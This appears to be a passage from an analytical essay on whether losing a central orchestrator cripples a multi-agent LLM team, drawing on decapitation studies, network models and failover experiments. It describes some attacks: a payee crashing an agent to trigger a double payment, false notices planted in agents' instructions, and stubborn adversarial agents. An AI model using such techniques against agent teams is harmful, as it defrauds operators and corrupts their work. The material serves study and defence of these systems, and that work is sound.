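Single wars can mislead, so political scientists have tried to count outcomes across many cases. They mostly study terrorist and insurgent groups, because governments kill or capture the leaders of such groups often enough to allow comparison. A former senior American intelligence officer summarizes this scholarship, including Jenna Jordan's work, in African Eye Report's *The War in Iran*, and writes that most scholars find that killing leaders can disrupt a group's operations but rarely causes the group to collapse.

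The best-known studies disagree about how much losing a leader weakens an armed group. *When Heads Roll* (Jordan, 2009) examined 298 cases of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004 and found that groups that lost a leader were no more likely to collapse than groups in general. Old, large and religious groups were especially resilient. By contrast, *Does Decapitation Work?* (Patrick Johnston, 2012) studied 118 attempts on insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns and found that when an attempt succeeded, the war tended to end sooner and the government was more likely to win. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Bryan Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that groups that had lost a leader died out at a higher rate, with the greatest effect in young groups.

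Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Each study in effect estimates

E = P(group ends, given that it lost its leader) − P(group ends, in the comparison cases)

Jordan compares the decline of groups that lost their leaders with the ordinary rate at which groups decline. But governments don't pick their targets at random. If they mostly target strong and dangerous groups, which would have lasted longer anyway, E will be too low and removing leaders will look useless. Johnston addressed this by comparing successful attempts to remove leaders with failed ones. A bomb that misses by a few metres was aimed at the same sort of group as one that kills, so the failed attempts serve as a natural control.

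Johnston's design is better for judging cause and effect if the success of an attempt on a leader is mostly luck. If failing groups also guard their leaders badly, the estimate is biased again, this time in the other direction, and E is too high. The outcomes also differ, since Johnston asks how a war ends and Price asks whether a group eventually ceases to exist, which can happen long after its leader's death. A group can lose a war and still carry out bombings for another decade, so both could be right about the same group.

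Price's result on age suggests that succession matters. A young group often depends on its founder and has never replaced a leader, whereas an older one probably has. Measuring how long groups go without a leader would test Fuller's unstated premise most directly, but outsiders can seldom observe this in a clandestine organisation.

### When losing the leader was decisive

In *Strategic Paralysis* (1992), Barlow, an American air force major who favoured the strategy, named four things it needs: a correct choice of targets, advanced technology, an enemy that depends on modern and vulnerable infrastructure, and control of the air. All four concern reaching the target and hurting the enemy by hitting it. The list omits how fast the enemy can replace what it has lost and what the attacker does next. These two factors seem to separate the successes from the failures better than any of Barlow's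 four.

The first factor is succession. In September 1992, Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist insurgency Shining Path. He had built the movement around himself and left no accepted heir. The police caught other senior members with him, and the government kept up pressure on the group. A year later Guzmán called for peace talks from prison. His call split the followers who were still fighting, and the insurgency shrank to a remnant. If the police had killed him, nobody else could have called for talks with the same authority.

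At Sedan in 1870, the Germans captured Emperor Napoleon III and an entire French army. But two days later politicians in Paris proclaimed a republic, which fought on for almost five months. *The Rise and Decline of Strategic Paralysis* argues that the French kept fighting because they did not yet believe they had lost, and uses the war as evidence that paralysis can win battles but not wars.

The attacker must also be ready to exploit the disruption. One of American doctrine's examples is the 1989 invasion of Panama, where attacks on command facilities and key units "paralyzed enemy decision making", according to the manual Venable quotes. She calls the operation relatively minor. Conditions also strongly favoured the United States, which already had bases and thousands of troops in the country and could almost immediately occupy what it had disrupted.

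In Iran the attackers reached the leadership within an hour but had no settled aim for the days that followed. *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime* (Rajan, 2026) describes American aims that moved between Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and the liberation of its people. Iran took about a week to name a new supreme leader. At La Caine the attackers had even less time. The German tank divisions had a commander again by the next morning, while the British armoured attack that had begun on the day of the raid took three days to reach Villers-Bocage.

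## The mathematics of losing a hub

Military history can't isolate the damage done by losing a headquarters, but a mathematical model can remove one node and hold everything else fixed. Separate models describe what happens when a hub disappears, when a replacement takes over, when errors pass through the hub and when the hub catches errors. Their results differ on whether a hub is a weakness.

### Removing one agent

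Researchers usually measure damage to a network by the size of the largest group of surviving nodes that can all still reach one another. In *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) trace this practice to the assumption that a system must at least be connected to function.

If the six-agent refund team is a star, losing the orchestrator leaves five workers with no links between them, so the largest connected group is 1. Losing any worker leaves a connected group of 5. In a chain, the largest group is 5 after losing an agent at either end, 4 after losing one next to an end, and 3 after losing one of the middle two. In a mesh, it is 5 whichever agent is lost.

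If the size of this group is used as a proxy for output, the loss L defined earlier is 83% when the star loses its orchestrator and 17% when it loses any one worker. Prediction 1, that losing the command node does the most damage, therefore holds for the star. It fails for the mesh, where L is 17% for every agent.

Accidents give a different ranking from attacks. If each agent is equally likely to fail, the largest group still connected averages 4.3 agents in the star and 4.0 in the chain, although the star has the worse worst case. The gap between accident and attack widens as a star grows. After one random failure, a star of 100 agents keeps about 98 connected on average, but only 1 if the hub fails.

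*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed the same contrast in much larger networks. It used two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, meaning the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as k^−γ for some constant γ, so most nodes have very few links and a few have very many.

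Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average shortest path between nodes unchanged, because random failures mostly hit nodes with few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. When the most-linked nodes were removed first, the network broke into fragments after losing 18% of its nodes. The even network broke up at about 28%, with little difference between random and targeted removal. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing the best-connected 3% was enough to break up the network.

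Later work narrowed the result. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, found the strongest evidence of scale-free structure in only 4% of the networks they tested, and the weakest in 52%. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that such networks are much less rare if the definition allows for the noise in real data. According to *Another view of the Internet's fragility* (2005), John Doyle and colleagues at Caltech found that the Internet's routers lacked most of the features that scale-free models predict.

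An operator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because they chose the team's layout. But a related point from *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* still applies, which is that having many links does not by itself make a node hold the network together, since its position matters too. In the refund mesh, every agent has five links, but none is critical. Attackers also need to know the layout. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* found that a targeted attack does much less damage if the attacker has an incomplete map and misses a big hub.

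*Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven real communication backbones. In ten of them, one of the most effective attack methods had to remove about half the nodes to break the network into fragments of around 1% of its original size. The eleventh broke up after losing 8% of its nodes. It had 127 nodes and only 129 links, so it was almost a tree. Agent teams in which orchestrators report to a higher orchestrator are also trees, so they would probably break up more like the eleventh network than the other ten.

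Researchers have not agreed on how small the largest group must be before a network counts as failed. Artime and colleagues list thresholds from 1% to 80% of the original size. At the 80% threshold, the refund star survives the loss of any one worker, while the chain fails if it loses any agent except one at either end.

The removal model also treats agents as interchangeable, which the payment worker is not. A mesh can keep all its remaining links and still lose track of its task if the missing agent held the only copy of the plan. The model also never restores what it removes. In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási acknowledged that error tolerance almost always involves change over time, which they set aside.

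### Replacing the hub

Engineers describe a component that fails and returns by its availability, the share of time it is working:

availability = m / (m + r)

Here m is the average running time between failures and r, as before, is the time until a replacement is running. Suppose the refund orchestrator fails once every ten hours of running. If repairing it by hand takes 30 minutes, its availability is 10 / 10.5, or about 95.2%. If a spare takes over in five seconds, availability is 36,000 / 36,005, or about 99.99%. Over a day, the orchestrator is down for about 69 minutes with manual repair and 12 seconds with the spare.

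These times can reverse the ranking that the removal model gives. While the orchestrator is down, the star's largest group is five agents smaller than usual. With a five-second failover, the team loses 5 × 12 seconds, or one agent-minute, a day. If one worker fails just as often but has no spare and needs the 30-minute repair, the group shrinks by only one agent, but for 69 minutes a day, so the team loses 69 agent-minutes.

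In the removal model, the orchestrator is five times as critical as that worker, but over a day the worker does 69 times as much damage. If both fail equally often, the orchestrator does less damage whenever it is replaced more than about five times as fast as the worker. A diagram of the team can't show this because it contains no repair times. Fuller's condition, c + a < r, also depends on repair time.

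The formula assumes that the replacement can resume work as soon as it starts. If the new orchestrator starts in five seconds but spends 20 minutes working out which customers have already been paid, the effective repair time is 20 minutes and 5 seconds, and availability falls to 96.8%.

It also describes a long-run average with failures arriving at a steady rate, but an attacker can choose a different rate. Even with five-second failover, crashing each new orchestrator after it has run for one minute cuts availability to 60 / 65, or 92.3%, and crashing each one after five seconds cuts it to 50%. A malformed refund request could have the same effect without an attacker if every replacement picks it up again and crashes on it.

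### How an error spreads

An orchestrator counts as available whenever it is running, even when it gives wrong orders. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this case with mathematics borrowed from epidemiology. It follows one false statement, such as "this customer's item never arrived", through a team that exchanges messages in rounds.

Let s(t) be a list of numbers, one for each agent, giving the probability that the agent accepts the statement in round t. An agent that accepts it has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that has accepted it has a chance δ of dropping it before the next round, through its own correction or an outside check. While few agents have accepted the statement,

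s(t+1) ≈ ((1−δ)I + βA)s(t)

The matrix A has a 1 where one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged, so (1−δ)I gives the part of the error that survives from the last round, and βA gives the part that spreads.

Over several rounds the error grows by a factor of about (1−δ) + βρ(A) per round. The number ρ(A), the spectral radius, measures how strongly the layout recirculates messages. The error grows if this factor exceeds 1, which gives the condition

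βρ(A) > δ

We can find ρ for the refund star by giving the orchestrator a weight x and each worker a weight y. In one round of messages, the orchestrator receives 5y and each worker receives x. The weights keep their proportions if 5y = ρx and x = ρy. Substituting the second equation into the first gives ρ² = 5, so ρ = √5, or about 2.24. In the mesh, every agent receives messages from five others of equal weight, so ρ = 5. For a chain of six agents that send messages both ways, ρ = 2cos(π/7), or about 1.80.

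The table sets these values beside the results for removal. The last column assumes that β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3.

| Layout | Largest group after the worst single loss | Average largest group after a random loss | ρ | Growth of an error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 4.3 | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| Chain | 3 | 4.0 | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Mesh | 5 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 1.20 |

With the same six agents, the error dies out in the star and the chain but grows by a fifth each round in the mesh. The links that protect the mesh against the loss of an agent also give a false statement more routes to spread.

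The star's total risk is lower, but more of it is concentrated in the orchestrator. By the equation x = ρy, the orchestrator's weight is 2.24 times a worker's, so an error that starts there contributes 2.24 times as much to the growing pattern. In the first round, five agents read the orchestrator's error, while only one reads a worker's. In the mesh, all weights are equal, but each agent has five readers, so an error in any agent is as dangerous in that round as one in the star's orchestrator.

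The model also makes prediction 3 precise, that intact links spread the errors of a disordered command. Cutting the orchestrator's links in the star reduces ρ from 2.24 to 0, after which any errors the workers already hold can only fade. Isolating one agent in the mesh reduces ρ only from 5 to 4. In the removal model, the same cut in the star was the worst possible damage. Whether an operator should make this cut depends on whether the orchestrator's instructions are correct.

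In a star, the agent with the most influence is also the one whose loss breaks the network, but this is not always true in other networks. In one family of clustered networks with no large hubs, Hu and colleagues removed nodes in order of the same kind of weight that gives ρ. This broke up the network slightly more slowly than removing nodes at random.

Xie and colleagues' own measurements show that an error can spread widely even when the growth condition rules out growth. They planted a meaningless codeword in one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with twenty trials per layout. Their chain carried messages in one direction only, so nothing an agent sent could return to it, and ρ was 0. The codeword still reached about 92% of the agents. The condition concerns errors that circulate and multiply, but an error can reach every agent down the line in a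 single pass. A refund chain that runs from the message reader to the reply writer would also be one-way, so the 1.80 in the table would not apply to it.

The comparison between star and mesh also assumes that β is the same in both, but in the experiment the best-fitting β was 0.67 for the star and 0.37 for the mesh. With five agents, ρ is 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, so the error grew by a factor of about 2.3 per round in the star and 2.5 in the mesh, a much smaller gap than ρ alone suggests. The fitted δ was close to zero in every layout, so almost any β satisfies the growth condition in a star or a mesh. It is also easier to get an agent to repeat a codeword than to believe a false claim, and agents have no particular reason to correct a codeword. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic and advise against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

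A more basic objection is that the model gives no weight to agents that contradict an error, while each extra agent that repeats it makes a reader more likely to accept it. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how a push towards or against a particular human value, such as national security, moved through teams of agents. A push at a central agent had the largest effect on the final answers, as the model would predict. But if the pushed agent also read many agents that had not been pushed, those agents diluted the effect. An orchestrator that hears from four correct workers may therefore resist a fifth that is wrong, and agents in a mesh may help one another resist errors more than ρ = 5 implies. The study tested values rather than facts, so the dilution could be weaker for a factual claim, such as that a customer's parcel never arrived.

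### A hub that checks its workers

An orchestrator that sees every worker's output can also compare the results and reject bad ones. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for the benefit. Suppose each of n workers makes an error with probability p, and let d now stand for the share of those errors that the hub catches. A given worker's error gets through with probability p(1−d). The team succeeds only if no error gets through, so

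failure rate = 1 − (1 − p(1−d))^n

Suppose each of the five refund workers is wrong 10% of the time. With no checking, at least one error gets through in 41.0% of cases. If the orchestrator catches half the errors, this failure rate falls to 22.6%, and if it catches nine in ten, to 4.9%. The orchestrator is the star's weakest point in the removal model, but here it is the star's main protection, and a team that keeps working without it returns to a 41.0% failure rate.

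Banu notes that the formula fits the direction of measurements by Kim and colleagues, who found that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 among independent agents and 4.4 under central coordination. He warns against using those numbers to estimate d. In his formula, the team's failure rate is at most n times one worker's, so five workers could not produce a factor of 17.2. The measured factors are averages over many tasks and teams.

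The formula assumes that workers err independently. If all five rely on the same misread complaint, they may fail together, and an orchestrator built on the same language model may misread it too. In that case, d could be close to zero for the errors that matter most.

It also assumes that the hub makes no mistakes of its own. If the hub spoils a case by itself with probability q, the failure rate becomes 1 − (1−q)(1 − p(1−d))^n. With d at one half and q at 10%, the refund team fails in 30.4% of cases, which is still better than with no checking. The benefit disappears once q reaches about 24%.

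An orchestrator can reject a bad policy decision before anyone acts on it, but it may see a wrong payment only after the money has gone. If it catches half of the other four workers' errors but none of the payment worker's, the failure rate is 26.7% instead of 22.6%. To get the lower rate, the team has to hold each payment until the orchestrator checks it.

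## Experiments in which agents crash

The availability formula treats r, the time until a replacement is running, as a single number. In a real system, r is the sum of three delays:

r = time to detect the failure + time to choose a successor + time to restore the task

The old orchestrator may also still be running somewhere, in which case something has to stop it from giving orders alongside the new one.

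### How a replacement takes over

The usual sign that an agent has crashed is that it stops sending or answering messages. Programs that work together send each other short, regular messages called heartbeats, or ask for a reply with a ping. One missed reply proves little, because the fault may lie in the link between two machines. In PANDA, the system Laws and Nita-Rotaru built, an agent whose ping goes unanswered asks several others to ping the same agent. If none of them gets a reply before a timeout, the first agent announces to the whole network that the silent agent is dead. The announcement can be wrong, so an agent that learns of its own removal cancels it by announcing itself again.

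If T is the interval between an agent's pings, the expected time to detect a crash is

T × e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58T

The formula follows if each agent pings one randomly chosen agent per interval. In a large network of n agents, the chance that no agent pings the dead one in an interval is about (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 1/e, or 37%. At least one agent pings it in the other 63% of intervals, so the average wait for a ping is 1/0.63, or 1.58 intervals. In the refund team, the five surviving agents each choose among five others, so the chance of a ping is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the average wait is about 1.49 intervals. More frequent pings shorten the wait but add traffic.

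The simplest way to choose a successor is to name a deputy in advance. In PANDA's star, the orchestrator can send copies of its plan and progress to one or more peers. Each of these peers watches for the orchestrator's failure and then starts a new orchestrator from its copy, without a vote. But a single deputy may also crash, and two deputies may each start a replacement.

Leader election by majority vote prevents that kind of double appointment. *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026) describes the procedure in Raft, a widely used election method. The leader sends regular heartbeats, and each follower has its own randomly chosen timeout for receiving them. The first follower to time out becomes a candidate and asks the others for their votes. If it gets a majority, it becomes the leader. Each election has a number, called a term, that is one higher than the last. According to *Branching Out* (2026),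 the central guarantee is that each term has at most one leader. With six voters, a winner needs four votes, so two candidates cannot both win if each agent votes only once.

But an election can fail to produce a leader. If a network fault splits the refund team into two groups of three, neither group has the four votes it needs, and the team has no new leader until the fault clears. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) also lists tied votes and persistent faults among the reasons an election may fail. Without a leader, a Raft cluster cannot commit new entries to its log.

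Electing a new leader can be quick. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a service for agents' shared data that runs on three Raft nodes, with a heartbeat every 250 milliseconds and timeouts of 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. In its test, the nodes confirmed a new leader in 1.95 seconds. That leader only orders changes to the data, which doesn't require a language model. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) adapts the method to teams of agents. Any agent can become leader, and a new leader announces its term and collects a progress report from each of the others.

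The new orchestrator then loads the latest checkpoint. This can't undo effects outside the team, so a refund that was being processed when the crash happened may already have gone out. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed twelve agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will happen exactly once. It also describes an attack in which a dishonest payee controls one of the agent's tools and triggers a crash just after a successful transfer, so that the restored agent may pay again.

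Two leaders can be running at once even if each term has at most one. The leader of term 4 may be cut off but still running while the other agents elect a leader for term 5, and it steps down only when it sees the higher number. Workers therefore need to check the term number too. A payment worker that has heard of term 5 can refuse any order from term 4. This check is a fence, a barrier at the point of action that refuses requests made under withdrawn authority. PANDA's chain has a similar safeguard for work that an agent reissues after a suspected crash. The new copy carries a higher generation number, and agents further down the chain drop any copy with a lower one.

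Even so, a customer could be paid twice. If the old orchestrator's order arrives first, the worker sends the money. The new orchestrator then orders the same refund under a higher number, and the check lets it through. To prevent this, the payment service has to identify each refund, for instance by its case number, and reject a second payment for the same case. Ordinary software should supply the case number, because a language model may word the request differently the second time.

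### What happened when agents crashed in PANDA

In September 2026 Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA against three other systems on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia pages. Every system had ten worker agents running on GPT-5.4-mini. In one version of the test, every agent could search all of a saved copy of Wikipedia. In the other, half the agents could search only one half of the copy, and the rest could search only the other half.

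An agent crashed with probability 0.5 at each step of a task, and a backstop ensured at least one crash per task. The table gives the share of tasks that produced any answer, right or wrong, and the F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The F1 scores are percentages, first without crashes and then with them.

| System | Layout | Tasks completed with crashes | F1, full access | F1, split access |
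|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Star | 0% | 48.5 → 0 | 30.0 → 0 |
| AgentNet | Chain | 0% | 77.3 → 0 | 51.4 → 0 |
| Internet of Agents | Tree | 0% | 81.3 → 0 | 68.1 → 0 |
| PANDA star | Star | 100% | 74.1 → 72.3 | 54.6 → 68.1 |
| PANDA chain | Chain | 100% | 75.5 → 68.2 | 53.2 → 60.4 |
| PANDA mesh | Mesh | 100% | 79.4 → 71.8 | 65.9 → 57.1 |

The layout cannot explain which systems survived, because the systems that survived and those that failed each included a star and a chain. The star with failover completed every task, while the chain without failover completed none, although it had no central orchestrator to lose. Internet of Agents was the most accurate system when nothing crashed, but when agents crashed it completed no tasks, like the other systems that failed. It took more than 100 seconds per task to fail because it detected a crash only when a subtask timed out.

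Since every task included a crash, the 0% results show that a single crash was enough to end a task, but they don't measure how often these systems would fail in normal use. With a crash probability of 0.5 per step, a five-step task would have a 97% chance of at least one crash even without the backstop. At one crash per thousand steps, that chance would be about 0.5%. The three competing systems also had no outside program to restart a failed task, which many operators would add. PANDA's developers ran the comparison themselves, on a single benchmark and with simulated crashes.

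With split access, the star and the chain were more accurate with crashes than without, the star by more than 13 points. Crashes shouldn't make a team better at answering questions, so the smaller changes in the table are weak evidence of how much a crash reduces accuracy. One possible reason for the gains is that a replacement agent sometimes had access to the half of Wikipedia that its predecessor lacked.

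The paper reports that at least one agent crashed in every task but doesn't identify which, and that is the most important detail for Fuller's idea. It also gives no separate result for losing the orchestrator. PANDA can replace a crashed orchestrator or worker, but the experiment could have produced the same 100% if only workers had crashed. The result is good evidence that failover saves tasks, but it doesn't show whether the orchestrator is the worst agent to lose.

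### The same team with and without failover

PANDA differs from its rivals in many ways besides failover, including how it forms teams and makes plans. A cleaner comparison adds failover to an existing team and changes as little else as possible. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) did this with two systems that write software, MetaGPT and RTADev, while randomly terminating their agents.

On tasks that involved building programs with a graphical interface, MetaGPT succeeded 70.5% of the time without crashes, 7.4% with crashes, and 66.9% with crashes and the added recovery layer. RTADev's success rate fell from 66.3% to 21.9% with crashes, and rose to 62.1% with the recovery layer. So most of the damage came from having no replacement for crashed agents.

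The layer, named after a cloud computing technique called a service mesh, puts a small program, or proxy, in front of every agent. The proxy starts a timer when its agent receives a request. If the agent doesn't answer in time, or if other agents repeatedly find fault with its work, a separate "meta-agent" creates a new agent for the same role. In the cost analysis, the proxies and other recovery components cost 5.5 cents out of a total of 17, about a third.

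Lee and colleagues also ran each agent in its own container on a cloud test system and overloaded its processor and memory, or disturbed its disk or network. Teams with the layer got 56% to 61% of answers right, compared with 32% to 39% for a team of debating agents without it. This partly answers the objection that simulated crashes are tidier than real failures.

But the proxies and the meta-agent, which form the new centre, never failed in the experiment, and Lee and colleagues leave such failures for the underlying infrastructure to handle. MA-Mesh's own orchestrator also does its main job, writing the team's plan and program code, before the agents start work. Crashing the agents therefore shows how well the recovery layer works while that layer is running. If the meta-agent crashed, the team would presumably carry on until another agent failed, and then nothing would replace that agent.

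### Losing the orchestrator compared with losing a worker

Testing prediction 1, that losing the command node does the most damage, requires removing the orchestrator and the workers separately. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, did this for teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks: crafting items in a Minecraft-like game, office work, document research and programming. The orchestrator planned, sent guidance, decided when to stop and wrote the final answer, but could not use the workers' tools.

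They removed agents in every possible combination and calculated each agent's Shapley value. This is the average change in the team's success rate when that agent is removed, across all combinations of other agents that might already be missing. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate most, by 16 to 34 percentage points. The median effect of removing an agent was under 3 points.

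In programming teams with no orchestrator, the coder mattered even more. Only the coder could edit the program, and removing it lowered the team's score by 62 to 64 points. Shapley values split the loss between indispensable agents, so losing a coder isn't necessarily twice as bad as losing an orchestrator. Suppose a team succeeds 64% of the time and always fails if either its orchestrator or its coder is missing. Each then gets a value of −32 points, although losing either one reduces the success rate by the full 64.

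Part of the measured loss from removing the orchestrator comes from a scoring rule, because Lu and colleagues gave some teams without an orchestrator a score of zero by definition. In their hybrid teams, where workers also exchange findings directly, the workers might have achieved something on their own, so the experiment may overstate the orchestrator's importance. The missing agents were also absent from the start, so no agent had to take over a half-finished plan.

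Lu and colleagues also kept the orchestrator but ran it on another capable model, GPT-OSS-120B, and its Shapley value generally lay between −4 and +3 points. This suggests that the role matters much more than which model fills it, whereas Fuller's generals would have been much harder to replace.

In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that, instead of crashing, keep answering normally while the quality of their work drops. Engineers call this gray failure. To simulate it, they switched two of six agents from a strong model to a very small one and left everything else unchanged.

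One system tested was a centralised team built with the AutoGen toolkit. Its manager, agent A3, took part in every task. The team got 63% of mathematics problems right when all its agents were healthy, 66% when only a worker, A5, was degraded, and 14% when only the manager was degraded. Each phase used different problems, which could explain a gap of a few points but hardly one of about fifty.

*MeshHeal* itself has no manager. Neighbouring agents score every piece of work, correct the worst of it, and compare each agent's recent scores with those of its peers. An agent whose scores stay well below its peers' gets no more ordinary tasks. In a longer test on three benchmarks, the system's accuracy was 83% before two agents degraded and 84% afterwards, while the AutoGen team's fell from 79% to 42%. However, the reviews use many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). MeshHeal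 used about 51,000 per task, compared with AutoGen's 15,000.

A central orchestrator can work around an unreliable agent if another agent has the same information. Laws and Nita-Rotaru ran a second test in which one agent always returned an irrelevant search result. When every agent had full access to Wikipedia, the Magentic-One star scored 52%, no worse than without the fault, while the AgentNet chain fell from 77% to under 2%. When each agent could see only half of Wikipedia, the star's score also fell, from 30% to 7%.

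Prediction 1 therefore holds fairly well for teams whose orchestrator has no adequate replacement, except where a worker has a tool that no other agent has. None of these experiments used a team with failover to compare crashing the orchestrator with crashing a worker.

### How long the damage lasts

Prediction 2 is that the damage outlasts the time needed to replace the command node. None of the crash tests reports r and the time to normal output separately, but the PANDA running times allow a rough estimate of the total delay. Without crashes, its star answered 200 questions, five at a time, in 464.5 seconds, or about 11.6 seconds per question. With crashes, it took 28 seconds per question. If the load was the same in both tests, crashes added about 16 seconds per question, including the time to detect them, find replacements and repeat lost work. Since a task could have several crashes,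 the delay per crash was probably shorter.

In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues also tested teams after giving both degraded agents their strong model back. The AutoGen team got 77% of the next set of problems right, more than in its original healthy phase. So the harm from a bad manager ended soon after the manager was repaired, which counts against prediction 2.

The lasting damage appeared in two systems without a manager. AgentNet scored 79% in the healthy phase but only 56% after both agents had recovered, and RAPS fell from 72% to 52%. Harder problems in the last phase can't explain these drops, because the other four systems all did better in that phase than in the first. AgentNet and RAPS both choose who gets a task from past performance, and the researchers point out that an agent nobody uses can't show that it has recovered. *MeshHeal* avoids this by giving excluded agents occasional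 test tasks, but it still took about 45 tasks to return a recovered agent to normal duty.

Wrong information can also outlast a restart. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault in a chain of arithmetic steps and checked whether the final answer was still correct. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always recovered. When an instruction was ambiguous, it recovered 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted context, conflicting results from other agents, or a step taken too early. Retrying after these last three faults reproduced the error and delayed its detection.

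In a separate run covering the harder faults, the model recovered in 67% of cases when it also received the correct value from the previous step, and in 8% when it did not. A checkpoint helps for the same reason, but only if the team saved it before the error. If the refund orchestrator has already wrongly recorded that a parcel never arrived, a replacement that loads this record will approve the same bad refund. *OrchestraBench* used one Claude model for every stage of the chain and planted its faults in the prompts. It did not test a real team or a crash, so its result applies to failover only by analogy.

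Prediction 2 looks wrong for tasks like the HotPotQA questions. The agents only look things up, so a replacement can repeat a lost step and lose only time. The refund team can't safely repeat a payment, so its recovery may take much longer, but none of the crash experiments here included a task with actions that are unsafe to repeat.

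## Studies of orchestrators that are present but wrong

Failover usually does not help when an orchestrator keeps running on a false belief. According to Prediction 3, intact links will spread such an orchestrator's errors through the team, much as Fuller hoped the German signal lines would spread panic. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by planting the same error in different places in a team and measuring how far it spreads.

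### One false notice, planted at the hub or at a leaf

The most direct comparison comes from Xie and colleagues, who also proposed the error-spread equation discussed earlier. They built teams in two toolkits, LangGraph and CrewAI. Each team was a star of four agents, with a supervisor at the hub and workers such as a coder and a reviewer around it. They added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's standing instructions, then tracked which agents relied on the notice in their own work. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

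The notice reached 100% of the system in both toolkits when it started at the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at a worker. The star's message routes explain most of the gap, because a worker's mistake can reach the other workers only if the hub repeats it.

The leaf figures are surprisingly low, given that a single worker relying on the notice makes up 25% of a team of four. If the percentages are average shares of agents, then in many runs even the worker with the notice in its instructions never used it, perhaps because the supervisor didn't call on that worker. Part of the apparent containment could therefore come from idle workers, so the tenfold ratio is evidence of a large difference but not a reliable measure of its size.

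Teams without a hub did no better. Xie and colleagues also planted the notice in the first agent of two chains and two meshes. It reached every agent in three of these teams and 89% of agents in the fourth, although several teams had a reviewer.

The outcome depends on more than the layout. In another experiment, the false claim arrived in an ordinary message, and Xie and colleagues checked whether it reached the team's final product. It rarely did when stated bluntly. When worded more credibly, it reached the final product in 98% to 100% of LangGraph runs but only 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs, although both teams used a star layout. The researchers think the gap arises because the two toolkits route and reuse messages differently.

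Suppose the refund team's orchestrator still has last year's policy in its instructions, which allowed refunds for 90 days instead of 30. Claims made between day 31 and day 90 go through, and the payment worker has no basis for rejecting them. If only the worker that drafts replies has the old policy, some customers get a confusing email, but the late claims still aren't paid.

### Why the workers don't outvote a wrong hub

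In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested a situation similar to five correct workers trying to persuade a mistaken orchestrator. Teams of six agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. One agent received a wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The agents then exchanged arguments for ten rounds. For questions that the team got right without the stubborn agent, the researchers measured how often the other agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

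They explain the results with a model from sociology, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which each agent's final belief is a mixture of what it thought at first and what it reads from others. Let ψ be the weight that an agent ends up giving to others, between 0 and 1. If a completely stubborn agent sits at the hub of a star with N agents, its share of the team's average final opinion is

share = 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

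The first term is the hub's opinion, which is one of N. The second is its influence on the other N − 1 agents. The formula has no term for how much the workers trust the hub compared with their teammates, because workers in a star receive messages only from the hub. A stubborn agent in any other position has to compete with other agents for influence, and the formula for its position includes the weight that its readers give it.

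The table compares the model with the experiment. The predictions assume that ψ is 0.5 and that agents give equal weight to everyone they read.

| Position of the stubborn agent | Predicted share, 6 agents | Predicted share, 100 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Any position in a mesh | 31% | 2% | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 23% | 1% | 24% |

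The close match for six agents is partly luck, since ψ = 0.5 is only an illustrative value and the two columns measure different things. The order of the three positions is firmer evidence, because the model predicts it for every ψ between 0 and 1 and it appeared in the experiment across six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

The column for 100 agents is an untested prediction, since the experiments used at most eight agents. If it is right, adding workers to a star almost eliminates the influence of one stubborn worker but hardly weakens a stubborn hub. Adding workers would therefore do little to protect the team from the hub's errors.

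The hub in this experiment had a central position but no authority. All six agents worked on the same question and formed an opinion before hearing from the hub. A payment worker has no opinion of its own about whether a parcel arrived, so a real orchestrator may mislead its workers more easily than the 65% suggests. But the stubborn agent also argued for its answer whatever the others said, whereas an orchestrator that has made an honest mistake might correct it when a worker reports that the parcel was signed for.

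### Hubs in a population of ten thousand

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked how many determined agents it takes to change a habit shared by 10,000. Their agents played a naming game in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole population, but it usually emerges.

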